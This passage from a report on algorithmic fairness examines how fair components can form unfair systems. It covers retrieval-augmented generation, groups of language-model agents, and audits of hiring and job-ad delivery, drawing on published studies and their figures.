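| **Both fixed** | 0.04 (in favour of B) | 0.25 |

In the second simulation, items in group B that scored high on one model tended to score low on the other. The remaining gap seems to arise because few items in group B score high on both models, so few reach the very top, where most of the exposure is. Similarly, few people in group B passed both steps in the hiring example. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the gap to a loss of symmetry, but the sum of the two models' scores would still be roughly symmetric.

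Components that are fair in isolation can therefore combine into an unfair system when the correlation between them differs between groups. If 40 people in each group had passed both hiring steps, or 10 in each group, the result would have had parity. When two groups have the same distribution of scores on each model, and the scores are related in the same way within each group, every method of combining the scores treats the groups alike. An auditor can check whether these conditions hold without rebuilding the system, but needs both models' scores for the same people or items.

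On real data, fixing the components separately worked fairly well. In an artificial credit score that multiplied four attributes from the German records, fixing any one of them reduced the gap between men and women from 0.22 to between 0.17 and 0.20, and fixing all four reduced it to 0.07. Wang and colleagues, who worked at Google, also studied a large recommender system in commercial use, with one model that predicts clicks and two that predict satisfaction. They took pairs of items, one from each group, of which the user had clicked on only one, and measured how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. It did so 59% of the time when the clicked item came from group A and 74% when it came from group B, a gap of 0.155. They first simulated fixes by altering recorded scores in three different ways, and later retrained the models with a penalty for unfairness:

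| Models fixed | Gap in the simulations | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.155 | not given |
| **Clicks** | 0.088 to 0.094 | 0.080 |
| **Satisfaction 1** | 0.074 to 0.078 | 0.088 |
| **Satisfaction 2** | 0.121 to 0.126 | 0.067 |
| **All three** | 0.022 to 0.024 | 0.013 |

This is good evidence that separate teams can remove most of a system's gap by each working on their own model. It also supports measuring the whole system, since no single fix was enough. But the simulations were a poor guide to which model to fix first. In the simulations, fixing the first satisfaction model helped most and fixing the second helped least, while retraining produced the opposite order. The retraining used slightly different data, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

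The gap can also shrink partly because the system gets worse for the favoured group. In two of the three simulated methods, fixing all the models raised accuracy for group A to about 67% but lowered it for group B from 74% to about 65%. For the retrained system, Wang and colleagues report only the gap.

They attribute the success to the correlation between the system's models. If the models always agree about which of two items is better, the combined ranking is as accurate as each model, so if each model is equally accurate across the groups, the combined ranking is too. But their theorem for this measure doesn't support the explanation, because it assumes that the accuracy of the combined ranking equals the sum of the two models' accuracies. This is impossible if both models do better than a coin toss, since the sum would exceed 100%. The case for fixing this system's components separately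 therefore rests on the measurements.

A platform could avoid the problem of composition by adjusting the final ranking instead. But it would usually need to know each item's group when it serves the ranking, and platforms often lack this information. Training each model to be fair requires group labels only for the training data.

### Why fairness has no rule like differential privacy's

The rule that privacy losses add up follows from how differential privacy defines them. A published result has a privacy loss of at most ε if changing one person's data can't change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε:

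P(result | data) ≤ e^ε × P(result | data with one person changed)

If an organization publishes two results with privacy losses of at most ε₁ and ε₂, the probability of seeing both can change by a factor of at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂, so the total loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂. This holds even if someone chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. Each team can therefore work within its own privacy budget without knowing what the other teams publish.

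The rule for hiring stages looks the same on a logarithmic scale. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a loss of 0.223, so three such stages lose at most 0.669, and the overall ratio is at least e^(−0.669), or 0.512. But the privacy limit still applies whatever the other components do, because it covers every possible dataset and every earlier result, whereas a hiring stage's ratio covers only the people who currently reach that stage.

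A hiring stage could offer an equally strong guarantee only by giving up most of its ability to select suitable candidates. Suppose the interview had to pass women and men at equal rates, whichever candidates the CV model sent. The CV model might send one woman and one man, so every woman would need the same chance of passing as every man, and the interview would be a lottery. A looser guarantee might require the lower pass rate to be at least 0.8 times the higher one for any mixture of candidates. Even then, no woman's chance could differ from any man's by more than a factor of 1.25. If the most suitable man had a 50% chance, the least suitable woman would need at least 40%.

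Differential privacy also survives further processing. More calculations on a published result can't increase its privacy loss unless they use the original data again. Group fairness, however, can be lost in later processing. Suppose everyone in group A has a score of 50, while half of group B score 30 and the other half 70. The average scores are equal, but an employer that interviews everyone above 60 will interview half of group B and nobody from group A.

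The two properties affect usefulness very differently. An average over thousands of people hardly depends on any one of them, so an organization can limit each person's influence and still publish an accurate figure. A hiring decision concerns one person and is useful to the employer only if it depends heavily on who that person is.

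## Systems built from language models: retrieval, filters and groups of agents

The proofs so far concern components that accept, reject or score people. Many newer systems contain a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and their components pass text to one another. One component may find documents for a language model to read, or several language models may discuss a case before deciding it. The proofs don't cover such exchanges, so experiments are needed to find out whether fair components can still form an unfair system and whether changing one component can still repair the whole system.

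### Where bias enters a retrieval system

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model reads documents before it answers. If someone asks for the name of a famous engineer, a typical system takes three steps:

1. A retriever converts the question and every document in a collection into lists of numbers, then picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, perhaps 30 of them.
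2. A reranker reads each of these documents together with the question, scores it, and keeps the best few.
3. A generator, which is the language model itself, reads the question and the remaining documents and writes an answer.

Bias can enter at every step. The collection may contain more biographies of men, the retriever may place them closer to the word "engineer", and the reranker may give them higher scores. Even with a balanced set of documents, the generator may name a man because of what it learned in training.

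A developer might try to make each part fair by choosing a generator trained to avoid biased answers and removing biased documents from the collection. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested this combination with two GPT-4o models and two Llama models. All four predicted students' reading scores less fairly with the screened documents than with no documents. On questions about social groups, fairness also worsened to some degree in most of the categories they tested, including age and gender.

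Their explanation is that documents make a model more confident. Some of the questions don't give enough information to tell which of two people did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The models gave that answer less often when they had documents. They more often picked a person instead, and some of those picks followed a stereotype. So documents that pass a fairness check can make a cautious generator less fair.

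Hu and colleagues also found that screening for one kind of bias at a time isn't enough. When the documents about race were fair but those about nationality were biased, GPT-4o's answers about race became less fair. But answers about physical appearance and socioeconomic status sometimes improved when documents on other subjects were biased.

*The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) reports that retrieval often makes small models, up to about 8 billion parameters, less fair. It proposes retraining the retriever or filtering out biased content after retrieval. The results with screened documents are a reason to test such a filter inside the finished system. Hu and colleagues ran a test with deliberately toxic documents. Having another language model summarize the documents reduced the toxicity of the answers most, while a standard reranker made little difference.

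### From the base model to the application

Developers usually build on a pretrained model that someone else has already tested for bias. Earlier research gave them little reason to rely on those tests. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2021) found no reliable link between bias scores for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and bias in the applications that used them. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) found that reducing a pretrained model's bias did little to reduce its bias after further training for a particular task.

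A retrieval system leaves the language model unchanged, so more of the model's bias might carry over. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) measured the bias of six language models, first alone and then inside a retrieval system. For gender, they asked 145 questions that either a man's or a woman's name could answer correctly, such as a request for a famous athlete, and subtracted the share of answers naming men from the share naming women. For politics, they asked 200 questions with one liberal and one conservative answer, and subtracted the liberal share from the conservative share. A score of −1 therefore means that every answer named a man on the gender test, or was liberal on the politics test.

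| Generator | Gender, alone | Gender, with retrieval | Politics, alone | Politics, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | −0.52 | −0.62 | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | −0.61 | −0.56 | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.81 | −0.47 |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | −0.53 | −0.51 | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| **Mistral 7B** | −0.67 | −0.66 | −0.81 | −0.52 |

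On gender, each system's score was within 0.10 of its generator's. On politics, the generators' scores showed which systems would lean furthest liberal but overstated how far four of them would lean. The generators' scores therefore predicted the systems' bias better than the earlier research would suggest, but the six models had such similar gender scores that the experiment can't show whether a less biased model would have produced a less biased system.

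### Repairing the system through one component

Kim and colleagues then left the generators alone and changed only the retriever. They trained versions that increasingly preferred documents about women, or conservative documents, and connected 20 of them for each task to each generator. The system's bias rose in a straight line with the retriever's:

system's bias = s × retriever's bias + generator's bias + remainder

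Here s is the generator's sensitivity to the retrieved text. At s = 0 the retriever has no effect, and at s = 1 any change in the retriever's bias passes fully into the output.

The original retriever scored −0.25 on gender, and the Llama 8B system using it scored −0.62. The system reached zero when the retriever scored about +0.38. Linear interpolation between these two points suggests that a balanced retriever would have left the system at about −0.37. The retriever had to favour women to make the system neutral, so an auditor who tested the retriever alone would have failed it. Like the orchestra that held back some equally good musicians, the retriever was unfair in isolation but corrected the system it belonged to.

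A retriever with only 109 million parameters offset the gender bias of a generator with 405 billion, and it found relevant documents about as well as before. But the retriever bias needed depended on the generator, especially on politics, where the retriever needed a bias score of +0.04 for Llama 405B and +0.53 for Mistral. Qwen 2 7B had such a strong political bias and such low sensitivity that no retriever could correct it.

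The equation describes how the system's bias responds to a change in the retriever, but it doesn't predict that bias from separate tests of the parts. Llama 8B scored −0.85 on politics and the original retriever −0.43, so without the remainder the system should have scored −0.85 or lower. It scored −0.50, so the remainder had to add at least 0.35. A developer therefore has to find the right retriever by trying several in a system like the one where it will be used.

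A single correction can also be wrong for some subjects. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, changed only the reranker. Each of their questions came with the names of a man and a woman who were both correct answers, and the system could choose either name, both, or neither. They measured the gap as

share of replies naming only the man − share naming only the woman

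With Llama 3 8B as the generator, the gap was 2.1 percentage points in favour of men on questions about actors and filmmakers, and 3.6 points in favour of women on questions about human rights. Across five of the topics, the average size of the gaps was 1.75 points, but gaps in opposite directions cancelled to an average of −0.04 points, so an audit of all five together would have found almost no gap.

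Separate tests of the retrieval steps wouldn't have revealed the problem either. On eight of nine topics in the first dataset, the woman's biography was more likely than the man's to be among the five documents that reached the generator. Yet the answers favoured the man on four of the nine topics.

Park and colleagues therefore trained the reranker on the generator's behaviour. For each document, they had the generator answer five times after reading only that document, and counted how often it chose each person. They then trained a separate version of the reranker for each topic to prefer documents that led the generator towards the person from the disadvantaged group, with a penalty for moving too far from the original scores. This table gives the average size of the gap across nine topics, in percentage points:

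| Change to the system | First dataset (RoMQA) | Second dataset (TREC) |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.69 | 1.56 |
| **Balance documents about men and women** | 1.93 | 1.12 |
| **Retrain the retriever, as Kim and colleagues did** | 1.62 | 1.43 |
| **Retrain the reranker for each topic** | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The share of correct answers hardly changed, even though all the training questions came from the first dataset. A single reranker for all topics failed, with a gap of 1.75 points on the first dataset, because it followed the direction that most topics needed. Balancing the documents, the most obvious way to make retrieval fair, helped on one dataset and hurt on the other.

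In an appendix, Park and colleagues argue that correcting one component can be enough. They favor correcting the reranker because retraining the generator is expensive, and a retriever that leaves out a useful document makes it unavailable to every later step, while a reranker only changes the order of documents already found. They also cite a theorem by Dwork and Ilvento to argue against correcting every component as the way to make a system fair. But the theorem shows only that correcting every component may not be enough. The support for correcting just one comes from the experiment, which roughly halved the gap but didn't remove it.

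The gaps were small before correction, and Park and colleagues chose topics whose gaps had the same direction in the validation and test data, so the method may work less well where the direction varies. The correction also depends on the generator. With Llama 3 70B instead of 8B, the gap on actors and filmmakers favoured women by 1.8 points, so a reranker trained for the smaller model would have pushed in the wrong direction. A reranker retrained for the larger model reduced the average gap by a third.

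### Biases that appear in groups of agents

An agent is a language model that makes choices or takes actions within a larger system. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 identical agents play a naming game. The program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five games, but its instructions didn't mention a group.

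Flint Ashery and colleagues tested groups of agents using four models, three from the Llama family and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With each model, the whole group came to use one letter. When the only choices were Q and M, agents with no history chose each about half the time, but groups settled on M more often than on Q. The researchers conclude that developers must test alignment in groups as well as in single models.

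Their data also show where the preference came from. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. Agents that had tried Q and then M, and failed to match their partner both times, went back to Q 45% of the time. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time. So each agent did favour M, but only after certain histories. Testing a single agent in isolation, without a history, misses this preference, but testing it with the histories that arise in the game would have found it.

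The same research group extended this work in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They recorded how likely one agent was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run with real models. The simulations closely matched experiments with real models. For very large groups, equations built from the same probabilities predicted which word would become dominant. The group's bias therefore follows from how one agent responds to its history and how the agents meet, even though the agent's first choice doesn't reveal that bias.

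This time the choices included words for social groups. Llama agents without a history preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Four models had nearly the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. Agreeing on a word to win points is very different from deciding who gets a loan, so these results show that a group can reverse its members' preferences but not that it will treat people unfairly.

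Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object to the original experiment. They argue that a rule in the program makes agents likely to repeat a successful letter, and that the models may have learned from their training data how such games end. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game, and many predicted that the players would settle on one choice.

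In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination from training data is a real risk. But they point out that the models they asked all answered that they were playing against one partner, not in a population. If every pair had kept its first successful letter, the group would have had trouble agreeing. Some Llama groups also switched letters after all their members had been using the same one. The contamination objection is stronger against the claim that agreement arose spontaneously than against the claim of collective bias, because an agent that expects players to agree still can't tell from that whether they will agree on Q or M.

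### Bias when several models make a decision

Two experiments come closer to decisions about people. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, built 20 systems of three language models each. The models discussed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult data, or whether a bank customer would default, using German credit records. They continued for up to five rounds until they all agreed. In one format, the models read one another's answers from the start, and in the other, each first wrote its own draft. For three of the systems, this was the difference in accuracy between men and women on the Adult data:

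| Models in the system | Each model alone | Whole system, in the two formats |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo** | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1** | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
| **GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4** | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

The first system was more biased than any of its members and the second was less biased than any of its own, so neither system's bias was an average of its members' biases. But the differences are small for a test on 488 people. If a third of them were women, a difference of two percentage points in accuracy for women would be about three people.

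Across all the systems, discussion usually reduced bias. Compared with a single model, the accuracy gap fell by a median of 3% on the Adult data and 8% on the credit records. The gap in true positive rates, which measures equal opportunity, fell by a median of 80% on the Adult data. In the worst cases, bias on some measure rose about tenfold, though a tenfold rise can start from a very small gap, such as one that grows from 0.2 to 2 points.

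Madigan and colleagues conclude that developers must evaluate such systems as "holistic entities" instead of analysing their components. The worst cases are a good reason to test every finished system, but they don't show that testing the models is useless. On most measures, someone choosing a system without testing it would have done better to expect it to perform modestly better than a single model.

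Longer chains of agents may be more worrying. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) reports on networks in which one agent gives a first judgement, four agents with different roles respond, and a last agent summarizes. With every model tested, the last agent's answers were clearly more biased than the first agent's.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced the bias themselves, which let them compare its effects in one agent and in several. The systems predicted whether students would pass a course, and the researchers secretly instructed some agents to favour women, or men, in borderline cases. They measured the resulting shift by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. If the predicted failure rate fell from 30% to 20% for women and rose from 30%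 to 35% for men, the shift would be 0.15.

The largest system had an agent that explained patterns in the data, an agent that made predictions, a conventional statistical predictor, and a judge, which was another language model. If the two predictions agreed, the system used the conventional one, and if they disagreed, the judge decided. These are the shifts on 395 mathematics students when the instructions favoured women:

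| Model used for the agents | Sum of the shifts with one biased agent at a time | Shift with all three biased |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| **Gemini 3** | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| **Qwen 3.6+** | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Wu and colleagues emphasize the result for Gemini 3, where the biases' combined effect was almost twice the sum of their separate effects. They write that other models showed similar patterns, but their figures don't support this. For three of the five models, the combined effect was smaller than the sum, and for GPT-5.4 the excess was small compared with the reported uncertainty. Even for Gemini 3, the combined effect was smaller than the sum (0.497 against 0.704) in a simpler system with only the explaining and predicting agents.

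The same experiment gives good evidence that one well-chosen component can protect a system. When only the predicting agent was biased, the average shift across the five models was 74% smaller in the system with the conventional predictor and the judge than in the simpler one. The protection depended on the judge, because the judge decides when a biased prediction differs from the conventional one. With Gemini 3, the shift was 0.141 when the explaining and predicting agents were biased but the judge was not, and 0.366 when all three were biased.

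## What audits of whole decision processes found

An auditor of a working hiring process usually has only its records, and can't rerun the system or swap components as the researchers in these experiments could. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, a public agency that finds candidates for local employers. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy, and together they cover September 2017 to September 2022.

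### Equal hires, unequal shortlists

Galdón-Clavell divides the agency's recruitment into seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one of its analysts.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
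6. The analyst reads these profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and decides whom to hire.

Women made up 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of the people hired, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The shortlists were less equal, depending on the kind of job:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
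| **Salary below €15,000** | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| **€15,000 to €24,000** | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| **Above €24,000** | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| **Part-time** | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| **Full-time** | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Counting hires can't show that women were less likely to be considered for the better jobs, because a part-time job at €14,000 and a full-time job at €30,000 each count as one hire. Women's profiles also matched lower-paid vacancies, with an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. The women's average was lower in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Among age groups, the gap in shortlisting was widest for people aged 46 to 55, with analysts shortlisting 13.3% of the men and 10.4% of the women.

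The agency doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions after they receive a shortlist, so the near-equality in hires is based on incomplete records. Many records must also fall outside the three salary bands, because analysts shortlisted 11.89% of men across all records, a higher rate than in any band. The vacancies for those records may not have given a salary.

Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of non-binary candidates, but this figure comes from only 285 records, or about ten shortlisted people. Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, the searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the dataset.

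Analysts used their own discretion to choose the keywords, run the searches and pick the shortlist, without written criteria or a record of their reasons. TalentClue lets them filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody knows how often they did. The clearest sign that the manual review mattered comes from real estate and architecture, where women were 27.0% of matched profiles but only 14.6% of shortlisted candidates. In healthcare, women were 70.7% of matched profiles, and their share of the shortlist was 4.9 percentage points higher.

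Even this doesn't show that the analysts were biased. TalentClue decides the order in which they see profiles, and the data don't include candidates' skills or experience. Galdón-Clavell accepts that the audit can't separate the effects of the candidates, the platform and the analysts.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also narrowed, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same years, the overall rate fell from about 18% to about 9%, which would have narrowed the gap by itself. But if both rates had halved, the gap would still have been more than 3 points. Assuming similar numbers of women and men, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher rose from roughly 0.7 to roughly 0.87. Galdón-Clavell found no record of a deliberate change that would explain this. The figures for salaries and contracts combine all five years, so those gaps may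 also have been smaller by 2022.

Galdón-Clavell concludes that an audit limited to the model would have found the system fair. But the comparison that missed the problems, between registered and hired candidates, measures the result of the whole process. Nobody tested TalentClue separately, so the audit can't show whether it would have passed such a test. The gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell measured one stage within the process and divided the vacancies by pay and hours. This is good evidence against relying on a single overall figure, and it supports more testing of individual stages.

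### A passed audit and unfair models

Better evidence about component tests comes from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses job applicants by how they play short online games. Its own researchers had found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

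For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. Employers are likely to reject the others without looking at their applications.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.90, well above four fifths.

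Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who had given their race. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the ratio for that group was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests. By this standard, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group for each of these positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

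Some of the models were at fault, and averaging over positions hid this. pymetrics had built 555 models, so the overall rate combined results from many models and did not describe any single one. In an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana compares the pattern to a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so the two gaps offset each other. The data suggest that this kind of cancellation mattered less than the averaging of positions with large gaps and positions with small ones. Only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants, so few models can have strongly favoured another group over them.

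Sorting positions by occupation wasn't enough to reveal the adverse impact in individual positions. For management jobs as a whole, Black applicants had a ratio of 0.87, which is above four fifths, but 14.7% of the individual positions had an adverse impact on them. The combined ratios fell below four fifths only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

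It's less clear why the models failed. pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before a client uses it, and outside researchers who inspected seven models for an earlier study found that their training did include a constraint for this purpose. The real applicants may have differed from the people on whom pymetrics tested the models, which is the usual weakness of testing in isolation. But Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how the company developed its models, so they can't confirm this explanation.

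They also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and about 60% of applicants hadn't given their race. The data don't show whom the employers eventually hired. An adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

The Stanford study therefore tested one component in use, looking at each position separately. This was enough to find gaps that the vendor's combined figures had missed, without following applicants through the rest of the hiring process.

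### Who sees the advertisement

Neither study can detect unfairness to people who never heard about a vacancy, because the records in both begin with people who had already registered or applied. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied this earlier step with an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They intended it to reach women and men equally, but fewer women than men saw it.

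Their explanation is that showing an advertisement to young women costs more because many advertisers want to reach them, particularly those aged 25 to 34 according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute. An algorithm that tries to get the most views for a given budget will therefore show the advertisement to more men. This is a real case of the competition between advertisers that Dwork and Ilvento modelled. Someone who inspected only the campaign's settings would have found them neutral.

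Later tests found that Facebook showed some job advertisements mostly to men and others mostly to women. In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness paid to show real job advertisements in several countries. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men received 90.9% of the views for jobs usually held by men, such as mechanic, and women received 78.6% for jobs usually held by women, such as preschool teacher. In response to earlier criticism, Meta, which owns Facebook, said it doesn't let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. But its delivery algorithm learns from what users click on, and Meta acknowledged that the algorithm can use data on gender.

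In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The institute found that the tests created a presumption of discrimination and that Meta failed to rebut it, according to the complainants' lawyers (Prakken d'Oliveira, *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*). The institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds.

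The French rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. Its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) describes tests in which a platform showed 94% of the advertisements for a childcare job to women and 85% of those for a pilot's job to men. The watchdog gave the platform three months to ensure that job advertisements don't discriminate, although its decisions aren't binding. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) identifies the platform as Facebook and reports that Meta rejected the ruling.

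The algorithm's predictions about who will click are a more plausible explanation for these results than price, though the percentages don't prove it. Price alone can't explain them, because if the cause were that women cost more to reach, the childcare advertisement should have gone mostly to men as well.

The percentages are also shares of an audience, not rates for each group. To calculate a selection-rate ratio, an auditor has to know how many women and men could have seen each advertisement. If the numbers were equal, a woman's chance of seeing the pilot's job was 15/85, or about 0.18 times a man's. Even if two thirds of the possible viewers were men, the ratio would be only 0.35. So the pool of possible viewers would have to be extremely unbalanced to account for the difference.

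Measuring delivery separately for each job reveals two large gaps between women and men, but combining the advertisements would hide them. If Facebook had shown the childcare and pilot advertisements equally often, to an audience with equal numbers of women and men, women would have received 54.5% of all the views and men 45.5%. That ratio of 0.83 passes the four-fifths test. Here, too, testing one component in place is enough to find the problem, provided that someone tests the delivery algorithm and not only the advertiser's settings.

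### Rejected by everyone

The problem with separate tests is harder when people can apply to several employers or lenders. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, imagine three companies and ten excellent candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of the ten. If all three reject the same two, those candidates get no offers. If each rejects a different two, everyone gets at least two offers. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases, so testing the companies separately can't distinguish the two cases.

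Toups and colleagues studied how often real systems fail the same people, using records of commercial AI services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The services recognized emotions in faces, spoken commands, or positive and negative opinions in text. For each of eleven datasets, the records showed which examples three competing services got wrong.

On one dataset of spoken digits, the services had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on

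0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 ≈ 2.7%

of the recordings. They actually failed together on 12.9%. Shared failures were more common than independence would predict on all eleven datasets.

Improving one service rarely helped the people whom all of them had failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service corrected 303 of its errors on a set of restaurant reviews, but for each one, at least one competitor had already been right. Across all the improvements Toups and colleagues studied, examples that both other services had also got wrong made up 27% of the errors available to correct but only 10% of the corrections.

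Some shared errors may occur because an example is difficult for any system. Toups and colleagues didn't adjust for this, because an example that is difficult for one kind of system may be easy for another, or for a person. They had no trouble labelling the failed examples they looked at. But if services fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent, that doesn't by itself show that they share a fault.

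The Stanford hiring data show a similar pattern among job applicants. Of the people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rejection rate across all applications, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more repeated rejection than independence would predict. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none.

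One reason is that the models share their inputs. An applicant's game results remain in use for 330 days, so a bad performance can affect every application during that time. Bommasani and colleagues also found 42 models in use at more than one company, though few people applied to two companies that used the same one.

They also asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people with usable results, but people can't apply everywhere. When the researchers limited each person to positions connected to their earlier applications through shared applicants, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of receiving no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with the 10 they would have needed if the decisions were independent.

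Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to employers' dependence on one vendor. They support this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, so even separate vendors would tend to reject the same weak candidates. The comparison therefore shows that rejections cluster among pymetrics applicants, but not how much of the clustering comes from sharing a vendor.

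Repeated rejection can also create a gap between groups that no employer or lender could find in its own data. Suppose 100 women and 100 men, all able to repay a loan, apply to the same three lenders. Each lender refuses 20 women and 20 men. If all three refuse the same 20 women but each refuses a different 20 men, then 20 women get no loan while every man gets at least two offers. Each lender still meets demographic parity and equal opportunity among its own applicants.

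In this case, better tests of each lender's model would not help if each test used only that lender's records. An auditor with linked records could see that, among people the first lender refused, the second refuses all of the women and none of the men. Testing a model in the setting where it is used can still work, provided the test takes the other lenders' decisions into account.

There is some evidence that systems can fail together more often for one group than for another. Toups and colleagues compared AI models and dermatologists on images of skin conditions. The models were more likely to all be right or all be wrong about an image when the skin was darker, while the doctors' agreement didn't vary with skin tone. But the doctors' results were more alike overall, so replacing models with people wouldn't necessarily make shared errors rarer.

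### What the auditor has to obtain

Tracing a gap to its source requires records from every stage, including those of people who didn't continue. Barcelona Activa kept no record of the profiles that TalentClue left out, so an auditor can't calculate what share of suitable women or men appeared in a search. It also didn't record the analysts' keywords. Without these records, an auditor can't tell whether the search or the manual review caused a gap, even with a complete list of shortlisted candidates.

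Missing information about groups can change an audit's result. In the Barcelona data, 24% of records lack gender. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 records, 380 of women, 380 of men and 240 with no gender given, and the agency has shortlisted 10% of each category. If the unlabelled records are half women and half men, and all 24 people shortlisted from them are men, the true rates are 38 of 500 women (7.6%) and 62 of 500 men (12.4%). The women's rate is then 0.61 times the men's, although the two rates are equal in the labelled records. This is an extreme case, but an auditor can't rule it out without knowing who left the question blank.

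pymetrics could collect applicants' race only if the employer allowed it, and applicants could decline to answer. Audits of repeated rejection also need some way to recognize the same person in different organizations' records. Bommasani and colleagues could do this because one vendor had given each applicant an identifier. Employers that use different vendors would have to link their records, which raises privacy problems that an audit of one employer avoids.

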